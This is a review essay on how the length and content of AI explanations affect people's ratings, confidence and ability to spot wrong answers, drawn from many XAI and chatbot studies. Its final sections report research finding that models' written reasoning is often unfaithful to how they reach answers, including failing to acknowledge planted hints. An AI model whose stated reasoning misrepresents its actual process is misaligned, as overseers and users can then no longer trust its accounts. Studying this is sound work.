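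Domnich, Välja and colleagues (2024) collected the ratings for *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*. They wrote 30 scenarios, varying the length of the explanations, the number of changes they recommended and other features, and 206 people rated each one. For satisfaction, people rated from 1 to 6 how much they agreed that the scenario "effectively explains how to reach a different outcome". They rated complexity from −2 (too simple) to +2 (too complex), with 0 as the desired level.

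In 2025, many of the same researchers analysed the data further in *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, after excluding ten people. High satisfaction ratings (5 and 6) clustered around a complexity of 0, and low ones (1 and 2) were more common towards both ends of the complexity scale.

The wording of the scale partly explains this peak, because someone who calls an explanation "too complex" is already criticising it and is unlikely to give it the highest rating. The finding also concerns perceived complexity, so it doesn't show how many words or recommendations people wanted. A text that one reader finds too simple may be too complex for another.

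The paper nevertheless describes complexity as partly independent of satisfaction. In a regression predicting satisfaction from all seven other ratings, complexity had a coefficient of only 0.08, compared with 0.36 each for feasibility (whether people could realistically make the recommended changes) and trust (whether the changes would work). But this regression, like Lim and Oppenheimer's, fits a straight line, so it can miss an effect that peaks at a middle level of complexity. For example, if satisfaction were 3 at a complexity of −2, 5 at 0 and 3 at +2, the best straight line would be flat, with a coefficient of 0, even though complexity made a difference of two points.

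A fairer test would vary the complexity itself and have people rate the explanations on a scale with no stated ideal. Liedeker, Düsing and colleagues did this in 2024 in *An Empirical Investigation of Users’ Assessment of XAI Explanations*, with 280 people and a system that predicted credit risk. Their explanations mentioned one, two or three features of the applicant, such as the size of the loan.

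| Features mentioned | Found it understandable | Found it sufficiently detailed |
|---|---|---|
| One | under 75% | about 35% |
| Two | over 80% | about 50% |
| Three | over 80%, slightly fewer than for two | about 60% |

The researchers call two features a "sweet spot" for understandability, but understandability fell only slightly from two features to three. Their significance test shows that the three groups differ somewhere, which doesn't establish that three features are worse than two. Ratings of detail were still rising at three features, so any ideal amount of detail must lie beyond the range the researchers tested.

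The effect of an extra feature also depended on the type of explanation. Plain explanations ("because of X, the prediction is P") became more understandable with each added feature. Ordinary counterfactuals stayed about the same, and a convoluted type with an "even if" clause became less understandable. The small drop at three features may reflect the awkward wording of the "even if" explanations more than a general limit on how many reasons people want.

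### Facts the reader already knows

The best amount of detail may depend on what the reader already knows. Blom, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable agency*, tested this with a logic-based system that drew conclusions about weather and illegal activity at sea. They could leave out three kinds of material from its explanations: restatements of facts already given, background facts, and the general rules that link the facts to the conclusion. One such rule is that a blizzard is likely when low temperatures, high humidity, strong winds and heavy snow occur together.

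The analysis covered 111 people, each of whom compared six pairs of explanations side by side. They rated both explanations in each pair from 1 to 7 on five statements adapted from the Explanation Satisfaction Scale. In seven of the nine kinds of comparison, the more complex explanation had the higher average for "satisfying". The table shows four of the nine, including both exceptions, with the average for the shorter version first.

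| Material added to the longer version | Satisfying | Sufficient detail | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linking rules | 5.09 → 5.74 | 5.41 → 5.97 | 5.12 → 5.94 |
| Background facts, without linking rules | 5.05 → 5.83 | 5.18 → 5.98 | 4.78 → 5.75 |
| Background facts, with linking rules | 5.77 → 5.71 | 5.91 → 6.26 | 5.80 → 6.09 |
| Restatements | 5.57 → 5.14 | 5.51 → 5.89 | 5.35 → 5.89 |

Background facts raised satisfaction in one comparison but not in another. The comparisons used different scenarios, and the facts differed in how obvious they were. One reader of an explanation of thunderstorm asthma was glad to learn the humidity. An explanation of a heatwave added that 35 degrees is more than 24 or 25, which readers called common sense. The five defence experts in a follow-up also wanted the system to leave out repetition and common knowledge.

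Adding obvious or unnecessary causes didn't make people more satisfied with the explanations, and may not have made them less satisfied. The average rating for "satisfying" fell in both of the last two rows, but neither fall was statistically reliable (p = .51 and p = .67). Blom and colleagues' claim that people gave these explanations lower ratings is therefore stronger than their figures support. They also suggest that people liked complexity in most of the other comparisons because the conclusions were themselves complex, as complexity matching would predict.

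The restatements raised the ratings for detail and completeness (p = .018 for both), although the paper's text reports no significant differences for this comparison. People did not find the longer explanation more satisfying, but they rated it as fuller even with the shorter version beside it, which made the repetition easy to see.

In one comparison, the longer explanations added both restatements and linking rules. In the blizzard scenario, the short version listed the four weather forecasts in one 24-word sentence. The long version, at about 300 words, restated each forecast and combined the forecasts step by step, but its only substantive addition was the rule about when blizzards occur. Across the comparison's two scenarios, the longer versions scored 1.33 points higher for completeness and 1.11 higher for detail, but only 0.32 higher for "satisfying" (p = .08). Averaging the three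 ratings into one quality score, as Gyevnar and colleagues did in the driving study, would give a gain of 0.92 points, nearly nine-tenths of it from detail and completeness.

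## Chatbot answers: longer explanations raise confidence but not discernment

Because a chatbot's answer to a factual question is either right or wrong, researchers can check whether readers' confidence in it is justified. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) found that longer explanations made people more confident in a chatbot's answers but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The paper appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025.

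### Nine versions of each explanation

The researchers used three language models that are now old. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions at high-school to professional level, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. After a model chose its answer, the researchers had it explain that answer in nine ways, combining three levels of certainty ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am sure") with three lengths.

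| Version | What it contained | Median length |
|---|---|---|
| Long | An explanation, with no instruction about length | 64 to 115 words, depending on the model |
| Short | An explanation in "as few words as possible" | 24 to 34 words |
| Bare statement | Only the answer and the level of certainty | 9 words |

Each of the 179 participants saw 40 questions, with one version of the explanation for each, and estimated the probability that the model's answer was correct. Every question appeared about equally often with each version, so a longer explanation was not a sign that the answer was more likely to be correct.

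In its summary of the study, UC Irvine (2025) says that people were more confident in longer explanations "even when the extra length didn't improve answer accuracy". The extra length could not have improved accuracy, because each model chose its answer before writing the explanation.

### What the Bayes factors mean

People were more confident after long explanations than after short ones, and more confident after short ones than after bare statements. Steyvers and colleagues measured the evidence for each difference with a Bayes factor:

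Bayes factor = (probability of the data if there is a difference) ÷ (probability of the data if there is none)

| Comparison | Bayes factor |
|---|---|
| Confidence, long against short | 25 |
| Confidence, short against bare | over 100 |
| Discernment, long against bare | 0.23 |

A factor of 25 means that the ratings are 25 times as probable if explanation length affects confidence as they are if it doesn't. The odds that length matters also depend on how plausible the effect was beforehand, so they are not necessarily 25 to 1. Someone who thought the effect as likely as not should now be 96% sure of it, while someone who gave it a 10% chance should now give it about 74%.

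The researchers count a Bayes factor above 10 as strong evidence. But a small effect can have a large Bayes factor if the data are precise enough, and the paper shows how much confidence rose only in a graph.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Discernment is how well a person's confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones. The researchers measured it with a statistic called the area under the curve (AUC), which compares every correct answer with every incorrect one:

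AUC = (pairs in which the correct answer got the higher confidence) ÷ (all pairs)

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Suppose a reader's confidence is 90%, 70% and 60% in three correct answers, and 80% and 50% in two incorrect ones. Pairing each correct answer with each incorrect one gives six pairs. The 90% is higher than both incorrect answers' ratings, while the 70% and 60% are higher only than the 50%, so the AUC is 4 ÷ 6, or 0.67.

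Now suppose longer explanations add 10 points to every rating. The order stays the same, so the AUC is still 0.67. But the reader's average confidence rises from 70% to 80%, although only 60% of the answers are correct.

In the experiment, the average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements. The Bayes factor of 0.23 means the data are about 4.3 times as probable if there is no real difference (1 ÷ 0.23), which the researchers call moderate evidence. The extra 55 to 106 words, depending on the model, did not help readers tell which answers were right.

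Both scores are probably lower than they would be in ordinary use. The researchers spread the three levels of certainty evenly across the questions, so "I am sure" was no more common with correct answers than with incorrect ones. Readers still relied heavily on these phrases, which added noise to their ratings. In a separate experiment, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations, and their AUC was about 0.59.

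The phrases could help readers when they were informative. Each model assigns its answer a probability that users don't normally see. The researchers selected the ratings for which the certainty expressed in the text matched that probability, and recalculated the AUC.

| Source of confidence | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own probability | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Readers of ordinary explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
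| Readers of explanations with matching certainty | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

The scores in the last row are slightly inflated, because the researchers chose the cut-offs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" to get good scores on the same data. But for GPT-3.5, the average over all possible cut-offs was still 0.65. Discernment was therefore better with a few words about certainty than with a much longer explanation.

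The participants also knew little about the subjects. They answered the multiple-choice questions after seeing the model's answers, and did no better than the model (51% correct, against 52% for GPT-3.5). When they overruled a model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. Readers who know the subject might gain more from longer explanations, because they can check the arguments.

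### Longer explanations also had different content

A bare statement gives no reasons, so comparing it with a short explanation doesn't really test length. Comparing long and short explanations is a fairer test, but the researchers changed the length by changing the prompt, so the model wrote a new explanation for each length. In the experiment with padded psychology explanations, by contrast, the researchers wrote the extra words themselves and made sure those words explained nothing.

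The paper includes all nine versions of the explanation for one physics question, which asks what a moving cart and a stationary cart have in common after they collide and stick together. GPT-3.5 correctly chose velocity. Its short, confident explanation says that velocity is conserved in collisions, which is false. The long one correctly says that momentum is conserved, and that the carts can't have the same momentum or kinetic energy because their masses differ. A reader who remembers some physics has good reason to be more confident after reading the long version.

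The unsure versions differ even more. The long one raises a doubt and then comes back to velocity, but the short one ends by saying that the correct answer is D, linear momentum. That sentence appears in the appendix but not in the main text's table of examples. Readers of the short version had an obvious reason, apart from its length, to doubt the answer. One example can't show how often this happened, but any such cases would exaggerate the effect of length.

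The extra text may also persuade people because it makes more claims. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation predicted its persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. If readers of explanations respond the same way, a longer explanation would raise their confidence in right and wrong answers alike. The researchers can't tell whether each claim persuades a little, whether more claims make it more likely that one will appeal to the reader, or whether people take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, which is the only one of the three possibilities that resembles a length bias.

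Controlling for length may not separate the effect of extra words from the effect of extra reasons. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) argues that an explanation which describes a benefit, or mentions what other people choose, is longer because of that content. In the study's data, differences in word count did not significantly predict which option people chose (odds ratio 1.24, 95% confidence interval 0.84 to 1.84). A better test for chatbots would add only padding to the short explanation, leaving its reasons unchanged. No study appears to have done this while measuring both confidence and discernment.

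### The effect may level off at about 50 words

In *Effects of AI Explanation Length on User Trust and Acceptance*, Maehigashi and Yamada (2025) had people choose a route with advice from an AI. In the first of two experiments, people trusted the AI more and accepted its advice more often when it gave an explanation, but whether the explanation had 100 or 300 Japanese characters made no significant difference.

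The second experiment added explanations of 50 and 1,000 characters. People accepted the advice more often with 300 or 1,000 characters than with 50, but acceptance did not differ among 100, 300 and 1,000. Length did not affect their trust ratings.

The researchers conclude that acceptance levels off once explanations reach about 100 characters, or roughly 50 English words. That figure is uncertain because they report an advantage over the 50-character version only for the 300- and 1,000-character versions, so the 100-character version may not have differed reliably from any of the others. Acceptance could level off anywhere between 50 and 300 characters, or about 25 to 150 words. The choice of route was also subjective, so there is no way to tell whether the people who accepted more advice were right to do so.

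A larger experiment with a newer model fits this pattern. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) had 752 people decide whether to hire job candidates, based on ratings of the candidates' education and experience and on ten past decisions. Participants made a decision, saw a recommendation from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and then decided again. One group saw only the recommendation, another saw it with one reason, and a third saw it with three reasons.

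In the second half of the experiment, people also saw a rating of the candidate's personality, which mattered more to the correct decision than either of the other two ratings. They knew the AI did not have this rating.

| What people saw | Final agreement with the AI, first half | Final agreement with the AI, second half |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 88.7% | 77.3% |
| One reason | 90.0% | 81.3% |
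| Three reasons | 90.7% | 81.7% |

Showing people one reason made them agree with the AI more, most clearly in the second half, when they had grounds to overrule it. Showing three reasons instead of one made no detectable difference. The personality rating improved people's accuracy by 18.2 percentage points when they saw no reasons, 16.2 when they saw one and 15.0 when they saw three. Chen and colleagues conclude that the reasons led people to neglect information that only they had. That probably explains part of the difference, but the reasons had also made people slightly more accurate in the first half, which left less room for improvement.

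The next table compares the three studies. The word counts for the Japanese explanations use the researchers' conversion, and those for the hiring experiment come from the one example printed in the paper.

| Study | Shorter version | Longer version | Effect of the longer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steyvers and colleagues | 24 to 34 words | 64 to 115 words | Higher confidence |
| Maehigashi and Yamada | about 25 words | about 150 or 500 words | More acceptance |
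| Maehigashi and Yamada | about 50 words | about 150 or 500 words | No difference detected |
| Chen and colleagues | about 60 words | about 180 words | No difference detected |

Extra length had an effect when the shorter version had about 25 to 35 words, but no detectable effect when it already had 50 or more, so the results may conflict less than they seem to. Longer explanations could still raise confidence beyond 50 words without changing what people decide, because agreeing with advice is a yes-or-no choice. Someone whose confidence goes from 70% to 80% will probably accept the advice either way.

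### Newer models and discernment

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues with models from 2025 or 2026. Some researchers have tested whether explanations by newer models help people spot wrong answers, but they varied the kind of explanation and let the length vary with it.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) used DeepSeek R1's answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. DeepSeek R1 writes out a long "reasoning trace" before it answers. Five groups of 25 people each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgment. The last column, calculated from the other two, is a simple measure of discernment.

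| Shown with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

People who saw the reasoning traces accepted many more of the correct answers and no more of the wrong ones, so their discernment improved as much as that of people who saw both sides of the argument. These figures don't support the abstract's claim that the traces made people accept answers whether or not they were correct. The closest comparison of lengths is between the full trace and its summary, and the full trace did slightly better. But each percentage is based on only about 100 judgments, so the margin of error is around 10 points and most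 of these differences could be due to chance.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) used text from ChatGPT to compare answers with and without explanations. According to Palod and colleagues' summary, the explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. In earlier interviews by Kim and colleagues, one participant said that "the more explanation" ChatGPT gave, the more they could rely on it.

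The paper's example shows how an ordinary chatbot explanation mixes reasons with padding. The question is whether more than two-thirds of South America's people live in Brazil. The answer is 12 words long without an explanation and 93 with one. Of the 81 extra words, 36 give the populations and the calculation of Brazil's share, which is 48%. The other 45 mostly repeat the answer.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) also found that explanations increased reliance on inaccurate predictions at least as much as on accurate ones. People who saw only the predictions already relied more on the accurate ones.

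By contrast, explanations clearly helped in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which used questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for US law schools. People who saw only the AI's predictions agreed with 62.5% of the correct ones and recovered from 27.5% of the incorrect ones. With a language model's explanations, those figures rose to 89.2% and 47.5%. LSAT questions test reasoning about a short text, so a reader can check an explanation against the question itself. This is much harder with physics exam questions or trivia, which may be why the extra words in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment did not help.

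### Medium-length explanations and planted errors

Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, studied length and discernment together. They had GPT-5 analyse 15 items from a test of critical thinking, such as whether a statement depends on a certain assumption. They planted an error in seven of the outputs, and 24 professionals judged whether each output was correct. The outputs were 42 to 150 words long, and the researchers afterwards sorted them into short, medium and long thirds.

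| Length of the output | Right judgments when the AI was correct | Right judgments when the AI was wrong (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 71.5% | 24.5% (12.7 to 42.2) |
| Medium | 81.1% | 54.2% (36.2 to 71.3) |
| Long | 79.5% | 30.7% (16.9 to 49.1) |

Regression estimates imply that people accepted 75.5% of wrong short outputs and 71.5% of correct ones, so they showed no discernment. For medium outputs, they accepted 45.8% of the wrong ones and 81.1% of the correct ones. For long outputs, the figures were 69.3% and 79.5%.

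Friedman and colleagues see a possible "sweet spot" at medium length and suggest that designers limit the length of outputs unless the user asks for more. The evidence is too weak to support that advice. With seven wrong outputs divided among three lengths, each group has only two or three, so one medium output with an obvious error could produce much of the peak. The confidence interval for medium outputs also overlaps with the other two. Since the researchers did not set the lengths, the longer outputs may have answered different kinds of questions.

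The errors were also unusual because the researchers changed only the conclusion and left the reasoning intact, so each wrong output contradicted itself. One participant noticed "a switch at the end". A real chatbot error may occur in the middle of an otherwise consistent argument, and a longer explanation could make it easier or harder to find.

### Letting readers change the length

If people want different amounts of explanation, no fixed length will suit everyone. Google's chatbot Gemini has let users shorten or lengthen a response after reading it. In *Shorter and Simpler*, Lee, Hua and colleagues (2025) studied how this affects users' opinion of the answers. They had 194 people ask Gemini four questions about controversial health topics. One group could not customise the responses, one could choose to, and one had to.

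Customising gave people a greater sense of control, and people who felt more in control were more satisfied with the responses and found Gemini more credible. Despite its title, *Shorter and Simpler* doesn't show that people preferred shorter answers. The researchers varied whether people could customise responses, not how long the responses were, and the paper describes options for lengthening responses as well as shortening them. People may have liked the responses because they had chosen how to customise them.

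*Unveiling the Nature of Generative AI Customization*, the researchers' own summary of their study, reports that a greater sense of control increased people's intention to check facts. How credible they found Gemini had no effect, although the researchers had expected people who found it more credible to be less inclined to check its answers. The study measured only what people said they would do, and did not test whether people who had customised a response were better at spotting false health claims.

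## Whether highly rated explanations help people more

Even if longer explanations get better ratings, that matters little unless highly rated explanations help people more. There is already some reason to doubt that they do. Longer chatbot explanations raised people's confidence without improving their discernment, and people rated long rule lists harder to use but answered about as accurately with them as with shorter ones. Other researchers have more directly compared people's opinions of explanations with what those people could do after reading them.

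### Reasons that explain nothing

A placebic explanation looks like an explanation but tells the reader nothing new. The idea goes back to a 1978 study by Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz, in which someone asked to go ahead of people at a photocopier. "Because I have to make copies" is an empty reason, since everyone at a photocopier has to make copies. It worked about as well as a real reason when the favour was small, but no better than giving no reason when the favour was larger. The psychologists proposed that people think about the content of a reason only when something prompts them to. Rating an explanation in a survey takes very little effort, so empty reasons may work especially well there.

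Earlier studies of AI systems had mixed results, according to the review in *Beyond Satisfaction*. In one study, placebic (empty) explanations raised people's trust in a healthy-eating recommender as much as real ones did. In another, an empty explanation increased trust only if people thought it came from a human. In a third, which used heatmaps to explain how a program classified images, meaningful and meaningless explanations had clearly different effects on people's confidence.

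### Choosing when to claim Social Security

*Beyond Satisfaction*, from December 2025, reports an experiment on US Social Security pensions, which people can start claiming at any age from 62 to 70. Those who wait get larger payments for fewer years. The researchers had 189 people choose the best claiming ages for ten invented individuals or couples, given their lifespans and benefit levels. After each choice, everyone saw the correct ages. A third of the participants saw nothing more, a third also got a placebic explanation from an "AI agent", and a third got an "actionable" explanation with information they could use in later cases.

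For a single person who should wait until 70, the placebic explanation said that filing at 70 would produce the most benefits. The actionable explanation said that the person would live a long time, so they should file later to get larger monthly payments. Everyone then did ten more cases without explanations and earned a bonus for accuracy.

| Group | Average error in practice (years) | Average error in the test (years) |
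|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 3.23 | 2.87 |
| Placebic | 3.36 | 3.05 |
| Actionable | 2.95 | 2.52 |

The actionable group made smaller errors in the test than the placebic group (p = .0025). Its advantage over the group without explanations was not significant for errors (p = .07) but was significant for bonuses (p = .04). Both groups had seen the correct answers during practice, so some people may have worked out the rules without an explanation.

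People were about equally satisfied with the agent whether its explanations were placebic or actionable. The difference was 0.04 standard deviations, and an equivalence test narrowly ruled out a gap of more than half a point on the 7-point scale (p = .048). But the satisfaction score averaged three statements, and only one mentioned explanations. The other two were about whether people enjoyed the agent and working with it, so someone could rate those highly without learning anything from the explanations.

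People also rated three other statements about whether the explanations had helped them understand the cases and given them useful insight. The actionable explanations scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher on these, but the difference was not significant (p = .09). A study with 63 people per group would detect a true difference of that size only about 40% of the time, so people may have noticed that the actionable explanations were more useful, even though they didn't rate the agent as more enjoyable.

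Test errors show the same contrast. People who made smaller errors gave higher ratings for how much the explanations had helped (a correlation of −.32 between rating and error), but not for satisfaction with the agent (−.07). However, they had seen their errors and bonuses before giving these ratings, so people who knew they had done well may have said the explanations helped even if the explanations made no difference.

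### The empty explanations were not matched for length

The researchers did not report how long the explanations were or say that they had matched them for length. The paper prints three pairs, so readers can count the words in those.

| Case | Placebic (words) | Actionable (words) |
|---|---|---|
| Single person, should file at 70 | 14 | 16 |
| Couple, both should file at 62 | 33 | 19 |
| Couple, should file at 67 and 70 | 53 | 45 |

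Across the three pairs, the placebic explanations have 100 words and the actionable ones have 80. If the other pairs were similar, the experiment compared longer empty explanations with shorter useful ones, and the extra words could have hidden some preference for the useful ones. That hidden preference would probably be small, because padding raised satisfaction by only about 0.12 standard deviations in the experiment with psychology explanations. Adding that to the 0.04 observed here gives a preference of 0.16.

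The sample is too small to show how length related to usefulness in the whole experiment. But in two of these three cases, someone who judged quality by word count would have picked the explanation that taught people nothing.

### Explanations of forecasts, with language models as the judges

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether well-written explanations improved decisions. The writers and judges were all language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, which are now old. The writers explained a program's forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use, in at most 200 words and six bullet points. In earlier work, explanations produced this way had scored above 4 out of 5 for qualities such as plausibility and coherence, but a language model gave those scores too.

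The judges always saw the forecast and the data behind it. In the comparisons below, they also saw how much each input had contributed to the forecast. The researchers compared the judges' accuracy with and without the written explanation.

| Task | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how wrong a forecast is | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| Predict how a forecast changes when its inputs change | 53.3% | 57.9% |
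| Estimate the error after studying five examples | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise a reliable forecast | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Recognise an unreliable forecast | 30.0% | 15.0% |

In the third task, the explanations accompanied only the examples. None of the differences in the first four rows was statistically significant, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that the explanations were useless. For the first task, the odds of a correct answer with an explanation could plausibly be from about 0.5 to 1.5 times the odds without one.

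The last row shows that explanations clearly made the judges worse at telling reliable forecasts from unreliable ones. To make forecasts unreliable, the researchers changed the recent consumption figures so that they were too low for winter or too high for summer. The explanations described how these figures had led to the forecast, as if nothing were wrong. Without an explanation, the judges called 95% of the reliable forecasts and 70% of the unreliable ones reliable, a gap of 25 points. With an explanation, the figures were 98.3% and 85%, a gap of about 13 points.

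The evidence that explanations raised confidence is weaker. In one experiment, average confidence rose from 3.81 to 3.95 out of 5 with the matching explanation and to 3.90 with an explanation of a different week's forecast. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that adding text raised confidence regardless of its content. But the rise with the mismatched text was not quite statistically significant (p = .051), and in another experiment the matching explanation made no significant difference to confidence.

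People might respond differently from a language model, which can read a table of inputs and contributions and so may gain little from a written version. Someone without statistical training might need the written version, but might also be more easily reassured by fluent text. Lukassen and colleagues expect the gap between quality and usefulness to be larger for people, but have not tested this. Their experiment used only high-quality explanations, so it can't show whether better-rated explanations are more useful than worse-rated ones.

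### Exam answers, with people as the judges

Palod and colleagues asked people to judge several kinds of explanation. People first decided whether an AI's answer to an exam question was right, then said whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached that answer.

| Explanation | Found it helpful | Judged the answer correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Argument for the answer (up to 250 words) | 83.0% | 58.3% |
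| Arguments for and against (up to 250 words each) | 72.4% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the reasoning trace (up to 250 words) | 64.0% | 56.2% |
| Full reasoning trace (no limit) | 56.5% | 60.4% |

People who saw no explanation judged 53.8% of the answers correctly. People rated the one-sided argument the most helpful and the full trace the least helpful, but those who saw the argument were no more accurate than those who saw the trace. The differences in accuracy could again be due to chance, but the differences in helpfulness ratings are much larger.

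The trace had no length limit, so the longest text was probably also the least liked. Raw traces contain doubts, repeated checks and notes about formatting. In the trace printed in the paper, for example, the result is followed by a discussion of how to write the letter "A" in the required format. Readers may have objected to this kind of content more than to the length.

People accepted 87% of the answers when they called the trace helpful and 36% when they called it unhelpful, but they were right less often when they called it helpful (56% versus 67%). The order of the questions may partly explain the gap in acceptance, since someone who has just accepted an answer is more likely to say that the reasoning behind it helped. With arguments for and against, people were right more often when they found the arguments helpful (64%) than when they didn't (51%).

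The study's title refers to "false trust", which Palod and colleagues define as the share of wrong answers among those that people judged correct. They write that traces and one-sided arguments significantly increased false trust compared with no explanation. But by their own figures, it was highest with no explanation, at 47.3%, and between 40.9% and 43.9% with the four kinds of explanation. They attribute the high rate without explanations to people's limited knowledge of the subjects, but they assigned people to the groups at random, so the other groups should have known about as little.

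A larger experiment shows more clearly that ratings can fail to reflect harm. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional chatbot. Its responses included an explanation, clickable sources, both or neither. Both additions made people more confident in their answers and led them to rate the response as better justified. But explanations made people rely more on wrong answers and sources made them rely less, a difference the ratings did not show.

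### Detailed accounts of training data

People may still have good reason to want detail. *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations* (Anik and Bunt, 2026) compared summaries with detailed versions of texts that describe the data an AI system learned from, such as how it was collected and what it contains. The study also tested whether revealing the information in steps, on demand, helped. The 32 participants used the explanations to assess AI systems and write critiques of them.

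People preferred the detailed versions and reported more trust and better understanding after reading them. They also found the detailed versions more demanding, although the average mental effort was only 3.5 out of 7. Revealing the detail in steps did not reliably reduce the effort, but it made people feel they had learned more.

It is less clear whether the detail improved their actual understanding. Anik and Bunt (2026), in *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI*, call the accuracy of the critiques a limited proxy for understanding, partly because people could draw different but defensible conclusions from the same information. They describe gains in perceived understanding but no matching gain in accuracy. Some participants read only parts of the detailed versions, so they may have felt better informed than they were. The summaries sometimes left people doubtful,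 which would lower a satisfaction rating but could be the right reaction to a system they knew little about.

The conference paper's abstract says that people preferred the detailed versions and that revealing the detail in steps did not effectively reduce the effort. A project page on Anik's website, *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026), says instead that people preferred the summaries, although detail revealed in steps produced the best critiques and took about as little effort. The conference paper is the more reliable record, so the study is not good evidence that people prefer simple explanations to useful ones.

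### A music recommender explained in full

*Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) provides clearer evidence that detail can help. The researchers gave 17 people with no background in computer science up to eight song recommendations and explained on paper how the system had chosen the songs. They separately varied the explanations' soundness, which is how truthfully each part describes the system, and their completeness, which is how much of the system they cover.

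| Version | How it explained the choice of song | Similar listeners shown | Overview of the whole process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and complete | The real method, with examples from its 100 decision trees | 15 | Yes |
| Medium on both | One decision tree that approximated the method | 10 | No |
| Sound but incomplete | The real method, with examples | 5 | No |
| Complete but unsound | A single feature, such as how danceable the song was | 15 | Yes |

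The researchers scored each person's understanding out of 10, based on the number of correct statements they made about the system minus the number of incorrect ones. Most people who read the medium version scored near the bottom, although the researchers had expected it to do best because it balanced information against effort. Three of the four highest scores came from people who read the sound and complete version. People who read either of the two complete versions named more of the features that the system used (5.5 on average, against 4.3) and fewer that it didn't (4.6 against 6.3).

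With only four or five people per version, these figures are suggestive at best. The gain also depended on what was added. Half of the people who referred to the overview of the whole process correctly described how the system chose artists or songs, a larger share than for any other sheet. Only two people ever mentioned the system's stated certainty about its recommendations. Word count doesn't capture this difference. People also had up to two hours, far longer than most would spend on a chatbot's answer.

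In this study, ratings partly matched understanding. People trusted the sound and complete explanations most and also learned the most from them. But when Kulesza and colleagues asked whether the benefits were worth the effort, the complete but unsound version scored highest, even though its readers trusted it least. A designer's choice of version would therefore depend on which rating they used.

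People also had trouble identifying what was wrong with an explanation. They rated its accuracy and completeness separately on 21-point scales, but the two ratings differed by only 1.5 points on average. Readers of the unsound version and readers of the incomplete version both rated their explanations slightly higher for accuracy than for completeness. Readers of the unsound version sensed a problem, since some asked why the system kept relying on one feature, but their ratings didn't show which kind of problem it was.

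### Useful explanations can be unfaithful

Soundness is close to faithfulness, and an explanation can be useful without being faithful to the process that produced the AI's output. For example, a student can learn from a chatbot's valid steps for solving an equation even if the model found its answer another way. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* therefore treats a chatbot's explanation as an account of why the answer is correct, which may differ from why the model gave it.

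Faithful explanations can also do harm. When Lukassen and colleagues altered the electricity data, the explanations accurately described how the program had used the false figures, and the judges missed more of the unreliable forecasts.

Readers' ratings are a poor guide to faithfulness. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 produced the answers, and a different model, DeepSeek V3, then wrote arguments for them after seeing only the question and the answer. Readers said in 83% of responses that these arguments helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for R1's own trace. Researchers disagree about how faithful such traces are, but V3 had no access to how R1 had reached its answers.

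Faithfulness also differs from correctness. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistently clear relation between how faithful a model's reasoning was and whether its answer was right, though models tended to be less certain of their less faithful answers.

### Longer reasoning is not reliably more faithful

Researchers can test faithfulness by changing a model's written reasoning and checking whether its answer changes too. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes four such tests from earlier work: asking for the answer without any reasoning, inserting mistakes into the reasoning, rephrasing it, and replacing it with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same despite the mistakes or filler, the model probably didn't depend on the reasoning. Researchers also put a hint in the question, such as an answer attributed to a professor, and check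 whether the model acknowledges it.

*Lie to Me* (2026) used hints and found no consistent relation between the length of a model's reasoning and its faithfulness. GPT-OSS-120B had the second-shortest reasoning, with a median of 951 tokens, and the second-highest faithfulness rate, 84.9%. OLMo-3-7B-Think had the longest reasoning, with a median of 3,818 tokens, and a faithfulness rate of 56.9%. The two models also differ in size and many other ways, so this comparison doesn't show that shorter reasoning is more faithful.

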